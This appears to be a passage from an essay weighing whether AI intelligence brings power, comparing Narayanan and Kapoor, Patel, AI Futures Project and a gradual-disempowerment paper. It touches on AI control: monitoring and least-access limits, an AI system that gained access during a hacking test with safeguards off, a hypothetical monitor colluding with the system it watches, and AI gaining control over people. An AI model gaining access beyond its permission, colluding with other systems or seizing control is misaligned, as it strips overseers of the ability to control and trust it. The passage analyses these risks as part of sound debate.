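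Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the link between ability and power. They say that intelligence is the wrong property for judging AI's impact, and that what is at stake is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They divide intelligence into capability and power to reason more clearly about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in which they contrast two views. In the first, more capable models more or less inevitably become more powerful, so the task is to avoid losing control of them. In the second, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, greater capability doesn't automatically bring more power, and safety depends largely on institutions, incentives and regulation.

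Unlike optimization power, power in this sense includes large effects that hit no target, such as an accidental flood. This is useful when discussing catastrophes, because the flood matters to people downstream whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

Patel (2026) reached a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, but came to think that this definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather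 than a single AI to outthink everyone.

The definition Patel started with sounds almost the same as Legg and Hutter's, but their formula doesn't imply that Stalin was a genius. It adds up how well an agent would do in every environment, and very few environments contain a Soviet state for it to command. Someone who inherits a strong position and chooses badly would score low. Patel's example counts against measuring intelligence by what people actually achieve, which is a definition by effects, but not against measuring it by the quality of their choices. It does show how easily a sentence that seems to describe one of these measures can end up describing the other.

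A commenter on the Forum replied that planning can lead to power. People need authority over others because no one person has all the abilities that a large project requires. An AI might run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals, and it might combine a great physicist's understanding of nature with a successful politician's feel for people. The commenter argued that machines can already do much of the physical work but have lacked the intelligence to understand the world. The commenter predicted that once machines have that intelligence, they will gain more and more control, so long as people build them and give them the opportunity.

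Narayanan and Kapoor would object to that last condition, since they want to limit the opportunities. An excellent planner that can't affect anything outside its computer is like Deep Blue with nobody making its moves. But a good planner may find opportunities that its owners overlooked. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the modest claim that a system can gain access through skill, though it happened during a hacking test with some safeguards off and was very far from taking over a country.

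AI Futures Project objects instead that talk of power obscures something obvious. It cites a half-serious paper which argues that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has no clear meaning. It is hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is, and in the same way Mozart was plainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to people who say that "more intelligent" means nothing. It doesn't answer the point about power, since one can agree that a machine is far more intelligent than anybody alive and still ask what it can do.

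The two sides disagree most directly about whether limits imposed from outside would keep an AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend auditing, monitoring and giving each system no more access than its work requires. In their guide, they conclude that people can keep control of AI without first making its goals match theirs, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which uses secure computers but also has to make sure that its own officers aren't working for the enemy.

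Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better AI improves human abilities, because people use it as a tool. If so, an AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them. That is fair, but it only helps if the AI those people use works in their interest. If monitoring software and the system it monitors shared a goal that their owners didn't, better AI would strengthen the two systems rather than their owners.

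Under either definition, showing that intelligent machines will be powerful takes more evidence than test scores. If intelligence means quality of choice, then games, examinations and puzzles can provide evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent, but the claim that this leads to power needs separate evidence about what machines can access, what resistance they would meet and how much a better plan would help. If intelligence means power, the step from intelligence to power is true by definition, but a high test score no longer shows that a machine is intelligent. A writer who uses test scores to establish intelligence and the definition to establish power is using "intelligence" in two different senses.

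Another argument for human loss of control avoids this step. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that even gradual improvements in AI, without any coordinated power-seeking, create a substantial risk that people will eventually lose influence over their societies. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines took over more of these roles, that dependence would weaken. The argument treats the economy and the state as processes with effects, so no machine has to be a brilliant planner or want power. Its central premise is about how institutions would behave if they no longer needed people, and it could be true even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power.
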